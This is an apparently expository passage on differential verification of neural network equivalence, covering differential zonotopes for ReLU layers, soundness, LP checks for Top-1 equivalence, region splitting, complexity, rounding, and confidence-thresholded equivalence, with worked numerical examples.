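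On a graph with d on the horizontal axis and the difference after ReLU on the vertical axis, the possible points lie in two triangles that meet at the origin. Both triangles lie between the horizontal axis and the diagonal, one for positive d and the other for negative d. A zonotope bound requires two parallel lines that enclose both triangles for all d from l to u.

Assume first that l < 0 < u. The upper line must not pass below the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the tightest choice goes through both. Its slope is

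λ = u/(u − l),

and its equation is λ(d − l), or λd + ν with ν = −λl. The lower line has the same slope and must not pass above (l, l) or (u, 0). At d = l, the upper line is at height 0, which is −l above the first of these points. At d = u, it is at height u, which is u above the second. The lower line therefore has to run max(−l, u) below the upper one. A new variable covers the band from its middle line, so its weight is half the width:

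μ = max(−l, u)/2.

The middle line is λd + ν − μ, and the complete form is

λd + ν − μ + μe.

If d has the same sign over the whole region, the fraction u/(u − l) falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The algorithm clips it to that range, so the slope is 1 if d is never negative and 0 if d is never positive. In both cases ν is 0, and the formula for μ stays the same.

The formulas for λ, ν and μ depend only on l and u, the bounds on the difference between the neurons, and not on the neurons' own ranges. If two neurons have inputs that range from −R to R, a single-network ReLU step adds an error of R/4 for each, so the naive difference has a new error of R/2. If the two inputs differ by at most r, the differential step adds an error of only r/2.

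### The running example, completed

Before ReLU, D holds −0.1e2, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Both neurons are unstable, so the last row of the table applies, with l = −0.1 and u = 0.1:

- λ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5
- ν = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- μ = 0.1/2 = 0.05

The offset ν − μ is zero, and the form after ReLU is

−0.05e2 + 0.05e5.

Differential verification gives bounds of −0.1 and 0.1, which exactly match the true range, while the naive difference gives −1.00 and 1.05. The differential bounds are tighter because they use a single error variable of weight 0.05 instead of two with weights about ten times as large.

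With a larger weight on x1, as in ReLU(10x1 − x2) and ReLU(10x1 − 0.9x2), the ReLU inputs range over about ±11, and the naive bounds widen to −5.50 and 5.55. The two inputs still differ by −0.1x2, so the differential zonotope has the same form and the same exact bounds as before. If f2 is a copy of f1, then l, u and μ are all zero, and D stays zero whatever the neurons' ranges.

A further layer shows how the variables of the three zonotopes work together. Suppose that f1 multiplies its neuron by 2 to obtain its output, and f2 multiplies its neuron by 2.1. By the affine rule, the new difference is 2D − 0.1Z2. The first part is −0.1e2 + 0.1e5. For the second, the zonotope of f2 after ReLU is 0.5e1 − 0.45e2 + 0.475e4 + 0.475. Together they give

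−0.05e1 − 0.055e2 − 0.0475e4 + 0.1e5 − 0.0475,

with bounds of −0.30 and 0.205. The true range is −0.21 to 0.20, and the naive difference would give −2.10 to 2.105.

The variable e2 appears in both parts, with coefficients of −0.1 and 0.045, which partly cancel. If D and Z2 used separate variables for the same input, the verifier would have to add the absolute values of these coefficients, and the bounds would widen to −0.39 and 0.295. The difference also includes e4, the error from f2's own analysis, but the small weight change reduces its coefficient from 0.475 to 0.0475.

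### Where the bounds remain loose

Even in the running example, only the overall range is exact. When x2 = 0, the two networks have the same output, but the form −0.05e2 + 0.05e5 still allows any difference from −0.05 to 0.05. This is because the two triangles meet at a single point at d = 0, while a band of constant width also includes space above and below that point. Later layers multiply this extra width by their weights, which widens l and u for the next ReLU step.

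In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this gap for a related problem, comparing one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. They split on the sign of d for a chosen pair of neurons, so each case has only one triangle to enclose. On 817 problems, their tool SABRE solved more and ran faster than methods that split on the sign of a single neuron's input. The exact difference within a triangle is still not determined, so their method remains incomplete.

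NeuroDiff's two limits can have different slopes, while a zonotope's must be parallel. Both methods give the same limits if d ranges equally far above and below zero, as in the running example. Otherwise, NeuroDiff's are tighter at a single ReLU step. With l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, the zonotope's band is 0.3 wide everywhere, whereas the gap between NeuroDiff's limits grows from 0.1 at d = −0.1 to 0.3 at d = 0.3.

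The pruned network from the first section is a more extreme case. Pruning removed the weight of x2 from the first hidden neuron, so the ReLU inputs differ by d = x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2, which is never negative. The slope is 1, μ is 0.5, and the form after ReLU is 0.5e2 + 0.5e5, with bounds of −1 and 1. The true difference lies between 0 and 1, and NeuroDiff's limits of 0 and d would give exactly this range. If the pruned network is instead f1 and the original is f2, then d runs from −1 to 0, the slope is 0, and the zonotope gives the exact bounds of −1 and 0. The quality of the enclosure can depend on which network the verifier subtracts from the other.

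The loose lower bound doesn't weaken the result in this example. The first output doubles the neuron's value, so the differential zonotope bounds the change in that output between −2 and 2. This proves ε equivalence for ε = 2, the smallest value for which equivalence holds. The naive difference has an upper bound of 3, so it can only prove equivalence for ε = 3 or more.

For neurons that have little in common, the differential step can give looser bounds than subtracting the two separate zonotopes. One example is the pair ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1), with x1 between −1 and 1. Their inputs differ by 2x1, which ranges from −2 to 2, and the differential form e1 + e5 has the same range. Subtracting the separate zonotopes gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5, and the true range is −1 to 1. The differential step is looser here because it starts from the bounds on d, and the difference between the neurons is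 larger than the range of either.

The two-triangle argument relies only on ReLU's slope staying between 0 and 1, so it extends to other functions with bounded slope. If a smooth function's slope stays between a and b, inputs that differ by d give outputs that differ by between ad and bd, and a verifier can enclose that region with parallel lines in the same way. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to pairs in which one network uses a function with bounded slope and the other uses a polynomial that approximates it. The bound then also accounts for the largest gap between the function and the polynomial.

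### Why the bounds are sound

Teuber and colleagues prove bounds for each individual input in the region. When the input variables are fixed at their values for that input, f1's output lies in what remains of Z1, f2's output in what remains of Z2, and their difference in what remains of D. Because this holds at every input, Z1, Z2 and D bound the two outputs and their difference over the whole region.

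The proof uses induction over the layers to establish a claim slightly stronger than the theorem. After every layer, a single choice of values for all the variables makes Z1 give f1's true values, Z2 give f2's, and D give their difference.

Both networks start with the same input, so D is zero and the claim is true. An affine step preserves the claim without changing the variables. The true difference after the step is W1(x − y) + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2), and the algorithm performs the same calculation on the forms.

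At a ReLU step, all existing variables keep their values, and only the new ones need to be chosen. The true output of each unstable neuron lies inside the band around ReLU in its network's zonotope, so some value of the new error variable between −1 and 1 gives that output. For D, the six cases without a new variable follow by substitution. In the other three, the true difference lies between the lower and upper lines, so some value of the new variable again gives it exactly. The claim therefore holds after the ReLU step too, and it carries through to the output.

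In the running example, the input (1, 1) fixes e1 = 1 and e2 = 1. The ReLU inputs are 0 and 0.1, so the outputs are also 0 and 0.1, and the true difference is −0.1. Z1 equals 0 when e3 = −1, Z2 equals 0.1 when e4 ≈ −0.895, and D equals −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.1 when e5 = −1. Using e3 in place of e4 would fail here, as the previous section showed. Instead, D has a separate variable for its own error, e5, and d limits that variable's weight.

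Athavale and colleagues adapt differential zonotopes to a single network with two different inputs. They used Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, to check the core results of their soundness proof.

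## How is an equivalence claim decided from these bounds?

After the last layer, the verifier needs only D to check ε equivalence, but it needs all three zonotopes to check Top-1 equivalence.

### Checking ε equivalence

The verifier computes the lower and upper bound of every output in D. If no bound exceeds ε in absolute value, the two networks are ε-equivalent on the whole region. The check requires one sum of absolute weights per output. In the running example, the bounds of −0.1 and 0.1 prove the claim for ε = 0.1.

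In the version with a further layer, f1 multiplies its neuron by 2 and f2 multiplies its neuron by 2.1. The bounds are −0.30 and 0.205, but the true difference never exceeds 0.21 in absolute value. The check succeeds for ε = 0.30. For ε = 0.25 it fails although the claim is true, and for ε = 0.20 it fails because the claim is false. A failed check alone therefore doesn't show whether the claim is false.

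### The linear program for Top-1 equivalence

The predicted class depends on the order of the outputs within each network, which the bounds of D don't show. Teuber and colleagues therefore use linear programs (LPs), which maximise a linear expression under linear constraints. VeryDiff solves one LP for each ordered pair of different classes k and j. It searches for a point where f1 predicts k but f2 gives j a larger output than k. The unknowns are the variables of all three zonotopes, each between −1 and 1. The LP is:

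- Maximise output j of Z2 minus output k of Z2.
- Output k of Z1 must exceed every other output of Z1 by at least t.
- For every output, the value in Z1 must equal the value in Z2 plus the value in D.

For Top-1 equivalence, t is 0. A confidence threshold leads to a larger t, as a later section explains. The equations in the last line add the differential analysis to the LP, which could otherwise combine outputs of f1 and f2 that lie further apart than D allows. If D were only the naive difference, the equations would always hold and exclude nothing.

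If the maximum is at most 0 for every pair, the networks are Top-1 equivalent on the region. For any input in the region, let k be the class that f1 predicts. By the soundness argument in the previous section, some choice of the variables gives the true outputs in Z1 and Z2 and their true difference in D. This choice satisfies the constraints for k, so for every other class j, f2's output j minus its output k is at most the LP's maximum, and therefore at most 0. Hence f2 also ranks k highest. If the constraints for some k have no solution, f1 never predicts k in the region, so that class needs no proof.

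The five-class collider networks require 20 LPs per region, and a ten-class digit classifier requires 90. The constraints depend only on k, so VeryDiff sets them up once per class and starts each new maximisation from the previous solution.

Two small classifiers built on the running example show how an LP can fail to prove a true claim. Let r1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and r2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose f1 outputs r1 + 0.2 and 0, and f2 outputs r2 + 0.2 and 0. Since ReLU never returns a negative number, both networks always predict class 1.

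For k = 1 and j = 2, the LP maximises −(r2 + 0.2), so it looks for the smallest possible r2. The constraint on f1 is r1 ≥ −0.2. The zonotopes do allow negative values here, because the band around an unstable ReLU extends below zero. Two limits then apply to r2:

- From Z2: r2 ≥ −0.5 − 0.45e2.
- From the link to f1: r2 = r1 − D ≥ −0.25 + 0.05e2.

Adding one tenth of the limit from Z2 to nine tenths of the limit from the link cancels the e2 terms and gives r2 ≥ −0.275. The LP reaches this value at e1 = −1 and e2 = −0.5, so its maximum is 0.275 − 0.2 = 0.075. With the naive difference, the maximum would be 0.75. The differential zonotope makes the maximum ten times smaller, but it is still positive, so the proof fails. The next section explains why this is typical when t is 0.

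### Testing candidates and splitting the region

A positive maximum may be spurious, because the LP treats the error variables as free, while in the real networks the input determines them. The verifier can test this by running both networks on the input given by the LP's solution. In the classifier, e1 = −1 and e2 = −0.5 correspond to the input (−1, −0.5). Both ReLU inputs are negative there, so each network outputs (0.2, 0) and predicts class 1. The LP's solution relied on r2 = −0.275, which is impossible because a ReLU's output is never negative.

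Teuber and colleagues test the centre of the region and the inputs that maximise the violation according to the zonotopes. For the ε check on the network with the further layer, D reaches its lower bound of −0.30 at e1 = 1 and e2 = 1, which is the input (1, 1). The true outputs there are 0 for f1 and 0.21 for f2. If ε is 0.20, this input is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. If ε is 0.25, it is not a counterexample, and equivalence remains undecided.

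Running the networks also catches errors in a verifier. In Teuber and colleagues' experiments, Marabou, a general verifier for single networks, returned spurious counterexamples on 13 problems for which all the other tools proved equivalence. The researchers reported these to Marabou's developers as a possible bug.

If none of the candidate counterexamples is genuine, VeryDiff halves the input region along one input, as ReluDiff does. The narrower range reduces the weights of the input variables and can make unstable neurons stable, which removes their errors.

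The tool has to choose which input's range to cut. An input's direct influence on an output is the absolute weight of its variable, since halving the input's range roughly halves that weight. But much of the bounds' width comes from error variables such as e3, and a zonotope doesn't record which inputs caused them.

VeryDiff therefore stores a list for each error variable, containing the absolute weight of each input in the affine form that entered the unstable neuron. If that form contained older error variables, the tool adds their lists, multiplied by their absolute weights. An input's indirect influence on an output is the sum of its stored numbers, each multiplied by the absolute weight of the corresponding error variable in the output. For each input, VeryDiff adds the direct and indirect influences over all outputs of both networks and multiplies the total by the width of the input's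 range. It then cuts the input with the largest result.

For the network with the further layer, the calculation is:

| Input | Direct, f1 | Indirect, f1 | Direct, f2 | Indirect, f2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| x2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.84 |

Both ranges have width 2, so VeryDiff splits the range of x1. On the half where x1 is negative, the new bounds are −0.23 and 0.20, which prove the claim for ε = 0.25. On the other half, the bounds are −0.27 and 0.14. VeryDiff has to split this half again because −0.27 is below −0.25.

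Cutting x2 first would not have helped, because the lower bound would have stayed at −0.30 on one half and worsened to −0.33 on the other. When x2 is negative, f1's ReLU input is always larger than f2's, but the enclosure with slope 1 still includes negative differences, as it did for the pruned network in the previous section.

The heuristic uses only Z1 and Z2, whereas ReluDiff estimates each input's influence on the difference. In this example, the input weights in D are 0.05 for e1 and 0.055 for e2, so choosing by those weights alone would have given the worse cut. Teuber and colleagues found that the heuristic outperformed simpler ones in preliminary experiments, but they leave a detailed comparison to future work.

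*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* illustrates how much such choices can affect running time. Its tool, NNEquiv, splits on the signs of ReLU inputs instead of cutting the input region. Splitting at every unstable neuron took 54,390 seconds in total on nine pairs of networks. Using zonotopes and splitting only when a proof failed reduced this to 2,489 seconds. After a further simplification of the LPs, the time ranged from 1,553 to 19,191 seconds, depending on the rule for how far to split. A simulated ideal rule, which was given the required number of splits for each case in advance, took 635 seconds.

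VeryDiff also saves work by dropping the variables of inputs that don't vary. If only 15 of an image's 784 pixels can change, the input zonotope has 15 variables instead of 784.

### Why splitting gives no guarantee of an answer

Teuber and colleagues don't claim completeness for VeryDiff, because it only makes axis-aligned cuts, each at a fixed value of one input. A neuron switches between its two linear pieces where its ReLU input is zero, and this boundary usually runs at an angle to the axes. For ReLU(x1 − x2), it is the diagonal x1 = x2. However finely VeryDiff divides the input square, the diagonal still crosses some boxes, and the neuron remains unstable in them.

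Even with a single input, repeated halving can miss the boundary. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

f1(x) = 2 − ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 3x),

while f2 has only zero weights and biases and always outputs 0. The output of f1 peaks at 2 when x = 1/3 and is never negative, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 2. Halving never produces a cut at exactly 1/3, so one box always contains this point in its interior. On the whole interval, the upper bound on the difference is 2.33. On the box containing 1/3, it falls to 2.17 after one halving and 2.08 after two. The excess over 2 halves each time but never disappears, so the tool never finishes the proof.

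A verifier that splits on neurons would need only two cases, x ≤ 1/3 and x ≥ 1/3, because f1 is linear on each. This kind of splitting can be complete because a network has finitely many neurons, though the number of cases may be exponential.

The example is difficult only because the largest true difference between the outputs equals ε. For ε = 2.1, two halvings are enough. In general, the bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink in every direction, so sufficiently fine splitting proves any ε claim where the largest true difference is strictly below ε. The practical obstacle is time, because halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image just once would produce 2^784 boxes.

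### How hard the problem is

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a violation of equivalence exists is NP-complete. Proving that no violation exists is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete.

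*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* established this for ε equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues established it for Top-1 equivalence. The certificate for a violation is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these states are fixed, both networks are affine, and solving a few LPs determines whether a violation exists.

To prove that Top-1 equivalence is as hard as any problem in coNP, Teuber and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether any input to a network f satisfies a given list of strict linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. This problem is NP-complete because a ReLU network can encode logical formulas. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) represents "a or b or c". It is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Further inequalities keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

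From any such problem, they construct two classifiers:

- f1 takes the first output of f and returns that number plus 1 and that number minus 1. It always predicts class 1.
- f2 subtracts the right side of each inequality from its left side, where every inequality has the form "left < right". It finds the largest result, m, and returns m and −m. ReLUs can compute this maximum, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

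f2 predicts class 2 exactly when m is negative, which means that the input satisfies every inequality. The classifiers therefore disagree somewhere if and only if the constraint problem has a solution. A fast and complete Top-1 verifier would solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Adding a confidence threshold doesn't make the problem easy either.

All known complete methods therefore take exponential time in the worst case. A single pass of VeryDiff avoids this because it consists of matrix multiplications and, for Top-1 equivalence, a limited number of LPs. But if one pass doesn't settle the claim, the number of boxes can grow exponentially.

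According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two networks with one hidden layer compute exactly the same function, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

Allowing a tolerance makes equivalence hard to decide even for networks with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard to decide whether the single output of such a network stays below a limit. This is a special case of ε equivalence in which the network is compared with a constant that lies ε below the limit, and ε is so large that the output can only violate the tolerance by exceeding the limit.

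Verification can still be hard when a network has few inputs and narrow layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Deciding whether the output stays within 1/8 of zero is coNP-complete even for these networks, because their depth is unlimited.

For bias-free networks with one hidden layer, the number of inputs does affect how long verification takes. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) examines whether such a network's output is ever positive, which is equivalent to asking whether one zonotope fails to fit inside another. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, d, but the exponent grows with d. Under a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve, the exponent must grow at least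 roughly in proportion to d for any algorithm.

In the worst case, verifying equivalence is no easier when the two networks are nearly identical. For example, let g be a network that is hard to bound, let f2 be g with its last layer's weights and biases divided by 1,000, and let f1 be g with those numbers set to zero. The two networks differ only by small amounts in one layer, but bounding their difference within a given tolerance is as hard as bounding g within 1,000 times that tolerance. Differential verification can therefore be fast only on pairs where the tolerance is large compared with the effect of the weight changes.

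### Rounding

The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic. A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding outwards, as DeepZ does, but Teuber and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because the deployed network also rounds.

The deployed network's result can depend on the order of its additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which comes to 0 instead of 1 when computed from left to right in double precision with rounding downwards. Different hardware may use another order or precision, so a bound on the real-valued network may not hold for the network in use. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

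Because of this problem, Teuber and colleagues excluded a set of earlier test cases in which the new network was just the old one with its weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* gives an average weight change of about 0.00009 for such truncated networks. With changes this small, rounding during execution could account for a noticeable part of the difference the verifier is supposed to bound.

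One response is to verify the program, usually written in C, that runs the network instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that common network file formats, such as ONNX, don't contain enough detail for this. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in proofs that a single network is robust to small input changes.

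A reliable limit on the rounding error would make it much easier to extend an equivalence proof to the deployed networks. If rounding changes each output of either network by at most ρ, a proof for ε guarantees that the deployed networks differ by at most ε + 2ρ. For Top-1 equivalence, the verifier could set t to −2ρ and require every LP maximum to be at most −2ρ. This would cover cases in which rounding changes the order of two nearly equal outputs. However, it is difficult to find a ρ that holds for the actual hardware and order of operations.

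The LP solver can also introduce errors. For one problem encountered during NNEquiv's development, the solver gave very different maxima depending on what it had solved before, or suddenly reported that the problem had no solution. A false report that no solution exists could make a failed Top-1 check look like a proof. NNEquiv therefore uses exact fractions to confirm that a case has no solution before discarding it.

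## Why does agreement on the predicted class resist differential verification?

Differential zonotopes can greatly tighten the bounds on the output difference, but this rarely helps to prove Top-1 equivalence. On a large input region, Top-1 equivalence is usually false, so no verifier can prove it. On a small region it is often true, but there the difference bound seldom adds to what separate analyses of the two networks already establish.

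### Why the claim is usually false on a large region

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which its two largest outputs are equal. Changing the weights usually moves the boundary, and the original and modified networks then disagree on the inputs between its old and new positions.

The running example has r1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and r2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.9x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Let f1 output r1 and 0.5, and let f2 output r2 and 0.5. The decision boundaries are the lines x1 − x2 = 0.5 for f1 and x1 − 0.9x2 = 0.5 for f2. They cross at (0.5, 0) and enclose a thin wedge on either side of that point. At (−0.45, −1), which lies in one of the wedges, r1 is 0.55 and r2 is 0.45, so f1 predicts class 1 and f2 predicts class 2. The outputs never differ by more than 0.1, and the networks agree on about 98.4% of the input square, but they are not Top-1 equivalent.

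Even a tiny shift of the decision boundary violates top-1 equivalence. Where f1's two largest outputs tie, both classes count as its top class, so the same two outputs must tie for largest in f2. Breaking ties by class number doesn't help. If f2 clearly prefers class 2 at some point on f1's boundary, it also prefers class 2 at all nearby inputs, including those where f1 predicts class 1. Top-1 equivalence on a region that contains part of the boundary therefore requires the two boundaries to coincide there, which pruning and retraining hardly ever achieve. Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove top-1 equivalence for large parts of the input space.

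Violations were common in the collider experiments, which tested 40 pruned networks on five region sizes with eight confidence thresholds, for a total of 1,600 queries. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of them, even though each query required agreement only where the reference network's confidence met a threshold of at least 0.5, and most thresholds were much higher. Each of these counterexamples also violates plain Top-1 equivalence, which requires agreement at any confidence.

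Of the 40 pruned networks, 17 had an accuracy below 60%, but these account for only 680 queries. At least 747 of the 920 queries on the other 23 networks must therefore also have counterexamples, even though the accuracy of these networks had fallen by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Verifying small neighbourhoods of individual data points avoids most boundaries, but Teuber and colleagues cite the objection that such a neighbourhood isn't necessarily a meaningful specification. Another option is to stop requiring agreement on every input. *SimCert* describes two compressed networks, one that exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and another that exceeds it on 10%. A worst-case verifier rejects both without showing how much they differ. SimCert instead certifies that the outputs stay within the tolerance on at least a chosen proportion of the region. This guarantee covers numerical closeness,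 but a similar one for the predicted class would suit the example above, where the networks agree on 98.4% of the square. Its weakness is that the inputs met in operation may be concentrated in the remaining 1.6%.

### Why the difference bound adds little

Now suppose that Top-1 equivalence is true on the region. For a class k and a rival class j, let m1 be f1's margin, output k minus output j, and let m2 be the same margin in f2. The argument against differential verification runs as follows:

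- Top-1 equivalence requires m2 to be at least 0 against every rival wherever f1 predicts k, which means wherever f1's own margins are all at least 0.
- The differential analysis bounds the change m2 − m1. Suppose it finds that the change lies between −0.3 and 0.3.
- Where m1 is at least 0, this bound only guarantees that m2 is at least −0.3, so f2 might still prefer class j.

If m1 were known to be at least 0.3, m2 would be at least 0, which would settle the comparison with j. But Top-1 equivalence uses a threshold of 0 for both networks, so m1 may be 0, and any decrease from there makes m2 negative. A tighter bound doesn't solve this. If the change is at least −0.01 instead of −0.3, the guarantee improves to m2 ≥ −0.01, which still doesn't prove that m2 ≥ 0.

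Teuber and colleagues illustrate this argument with a sketch of the output zonotopes. When f1's first output is unrestricted, subtracting the differential zonotope from Z1 can give a region that extends beyond Z2, which gives no new information about f2. When they restrict f1's first output to at least 0.6, the same subtraction shows that f2's first output is positive.

The two classifiers from the previous section show the effect in numbers. There f1 outputs r1 + 0.2 and 0, and f2 outputs r2 + 0.2 and 0. Replace 0.2 by a constant C. Both networks predict class 1 everywhere for every positive C, so Top-1 equivalence is true. The proof for class 1 succeeds if the maximum of its linear program (LP) is at most 0. Without splitting the region, the maxima are:

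| C | Naive difference | Differential zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The differential zonotope always reduces the maximum to a tenth, but both maxima reach 0 at the same value of C. With both methods, the LP for class 2 succeeds only when C exceeds 1, because f1's own zonotope then rules out class 2. The two methods therefore prove equivalence for exactly the same values of C, even though the differential zonotope bounds the difference much more tightly.

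The proof lacks a tight enough bound on f1's margin. With C = 0.2, f1's true margin for class 1 is never below 0.2, and f2's margin is never more than 0.1 lower than f1's, so these two facts together would prove the claim. The differential zonotope supplies the limit of 0.1, but the separate analysis of f1 is about as loose as that of f2, so the LP includes spurious points where f1's margin is 0. A difference bound can only carry bounds on f1 over to f2, and for similar networks the separate bounds are usually about equally tight.

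Requiring a minimum margin would supply the missing information. If the LPs only had to consider points where f1's predicted class leads by at least 0.1, they would all succeed with the differential zonotope, and the proof would cover the whole square. The naive difference would require a margin of about 1.03, which f1 reaches on only 17% of the square. The confidence threshold in the next section imposes a minimum margin. Alternatively, an owner who has already proved with a slower method that the margin of the reference network f1 stays above 0.1 on the region could add this fact to the LPs as a constraint.

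### Does the argument apply to every abstract domain?

Teuber and colleagues claim that the limitation doesn't depend on zonotopes. Other shapes would give different regions, but the threshold for Top-1 equivalence would still be the same for both networks. They assume that the bound on the change in the margin extends below zero, which they consider likely. This assumption can fail, and even when it holds, the conclusion doesn't always follow.

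If the two networks are identical, D stays zero, so m2 equals m1. Every LP has a maximum of at most 0, and a single pass proves Top-1 equivalence even on a region that contains part of the decision boundary. The naive difference can fail there, even for identical networks. This exception has little practical value, because comparing the weights would give the same answer.

**One-sided changes.** Suppose that f1 has two classes and that f2 is the same network with class 1's output bias raised by 0.1. Class 1's margin rises by 0.1 on every input, so every input that f1 assigns to class 1 stays in class 1 under f2. The differential zonotope proves this part of the claim without information about f1's margin. But class 2's margin falls by 0.1, so inputs that f1 assigns to class 2 by a margin below 0.1 change class. A one-sided bound therefore proves full agreement only if the verifier can also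 show that f1 never predicts class 2 in the region.

Two networks can differ by an amount that depends on the margin and still predict the same class. Let f1 output r1 and 0.5, and let f2 output 2r1 and 1, with identical hidden neurons. The margin of f2 is always twice that of f1, so their decision boundaries coincide. Temperature scaling, a common way to adjust a classifier's confidence, also multiplies all of a network's outputs by the same positive number.

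In this example, the differential zonotope is zero after the ReLU step. Let h be the affine form of f2's hidden neuron. At the last affine step, the weight is 2 in f2 and 1 in f1, so D becomes −h for the first output and −0.5 for the second. The change in the margin, m2 − m1, is therefore h − 0.5, with bounds of −1.5 and 1.5.

The LPs prove Top-1 equivalence without splitting the region, even though the bound extends well below zero and the differential zonotope should therefore be useless by the argument above. They require Z1 to equal Z2 plus D, which makes f1's first output 2h − h = h. The second outputs are 0.5 for f1 and 1 for f2, so f2's margin is exactly twice f1's at every point the LPs consider, and it can't be negative where f1's margin is positive. With the naive difference, the LP for class 1 has a maximum of 2, and the proof fails.

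Teuber and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad if it covers every difference bound that extends below zero. A negative change only matters if it can occur where f1's margin is too small to offset it. Plain interval bounds can't show whether this is possible, but a zonotope sometimes can, because it shares variables with the outputs. After ordinary pruning or retraining, however, nothing prevents the margin from falling near the boundary, so the assumption is realistic.

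Suppose that the analysis of f1 alone proves a margin of at least 0.4 throughout the region, and that the margin falls by at most 0.3 from f1 to f2. Then f2's margin is at least 0.1, even if the analysis of f2 alone only gives a lower bound of −0.05. But this requires a much tighter analysis of f1 than of f2, which is unusual for similar networks. If the two analyses are about equally tight, f2's own lower bound will usually be positive too, and the verifier doesn't need the differential zonotope.

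Teuber and colleagues support their claim with an argument and an experiment, not a theorem. In the introduction they say that they demonstrate a fundamental limitation, but in the appendix they describe a theoretical intuition for why differential reasoning rarely helps. The exceptions above show that it sometimes does, which is consistent with the wording in the appendix.

### The experiment with and without differential zonotopes

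Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff on Top-1 queries for networks that recognise handwritten digits, once with the differential zonotope and once with the naive difference. The rest of the tool was the same, and each query had a two-minute time limit. The input regions came from 100 reference images. In some regions, every pixel could vary by up to 3, 4 or 5 units, and in others, 15, 18 or 21 selected pixels could take any value.

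In one set of queries, the new networks had lost 5% of their neurons. In the other, they had lost 21% or 51% of their weights, and the researchers had then trained them further to recover accuracy. The results were:

| New networks | Version of VeryDiff | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of neurons removed (1,199 queries) | Differential zonotope | 885 | 53 | 261 |
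| | Naive difference | 895 | 74 | 230 |
| 21% or 51% of weights removed, then retrained (2,400 queries) | Differential zonotope | 1,401 | 131 | 868 |
| | Naive difference | 1,433 | 152 | 815 |

With the differential zonotope, the verifier found 1 to 2% fewer proofs and 14% and 28% fewer counterexamples in the two sets. On queries that both versions solved, the version with the differential zonotope typically took about a quarter longer (a median speedup of 0.8 in both sets).

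Teuber and colleagues attribute the losses to the time spent computing the differential zonotope. When VeryDiff skips this computation, it can divide the region into more boxes within the time limit. Smaller boxes tighten the bounds on each network, which a Top-1 proof needs, and provide more candidate inputs to test as counterexamples. The additional candidates may explain why the number of counterexamples changed more than the number of proofs.

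Poor difference bounds are unlikely to explain the result. On the benchmark family with retrained networks, the differential zonotope more than quadrupled the number of ε equivalence proofs. The bounds were clearly tighter there, but they didn't help prove Top-1 equivalence.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* describes an earlier tool that checks Top-1 equivalence without differential zonotopes. It uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but can also carry linear constraints on their variables. The tool divides an output set by predicted class and uses LPs to bound the differences between outputs on each part. Once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU input, the separate analyses of the two networks have no approximation errors for a differential zonotope to remove.

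The experiment covers one tool, one abstract domain and one image-recognition task, so it can't establish a limit for every form of differential verification. Its regions also suit separate analysis because they surround individual images, where a classifier often has a large margin. The naive version by itself proved 60% of the queries in one set and 75% in the other. The totals don't show how many queries only one version solved, so there could be some gains they don't reflect. On at least one query, the differential zonotope was 17.4 times as fast as the naive difference.

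## What does a confidence threshold change, and what does it guarantee?

Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker property than Top-1 equivalence. It requires the new network f2 to agree with the reference network f1 only on inputs that f1 classifies with high confidence. This restriction is meant to supply the minimum margin that a difference bound needs.

### Softmax confidence and δ-Top-1 equivalence

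A classifier's outputs can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive scores that add up to 1. If the outputs are z1, …, zn, the score of class i is

e^(zi) / (e^(z1) + … + e^(zn)).

The network's softmax confidence is its largest score, which belongs to the predicted class. Adding the same number to every output leaves the scores unchanged, so confidence depends only on the margins, the differences between outputs. With two classes and a margin of m, confidence equals 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.5 for a margin of 0 and 0.90 for a margin of 2.2.

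Let δ be a threshold between 0.5 and 1. The new network f2 is **δ-Top-1 equivalent** to f1 on a region if f2 predicts the same class as f1 whenever f1's confidence on an input in that region is at least δ.

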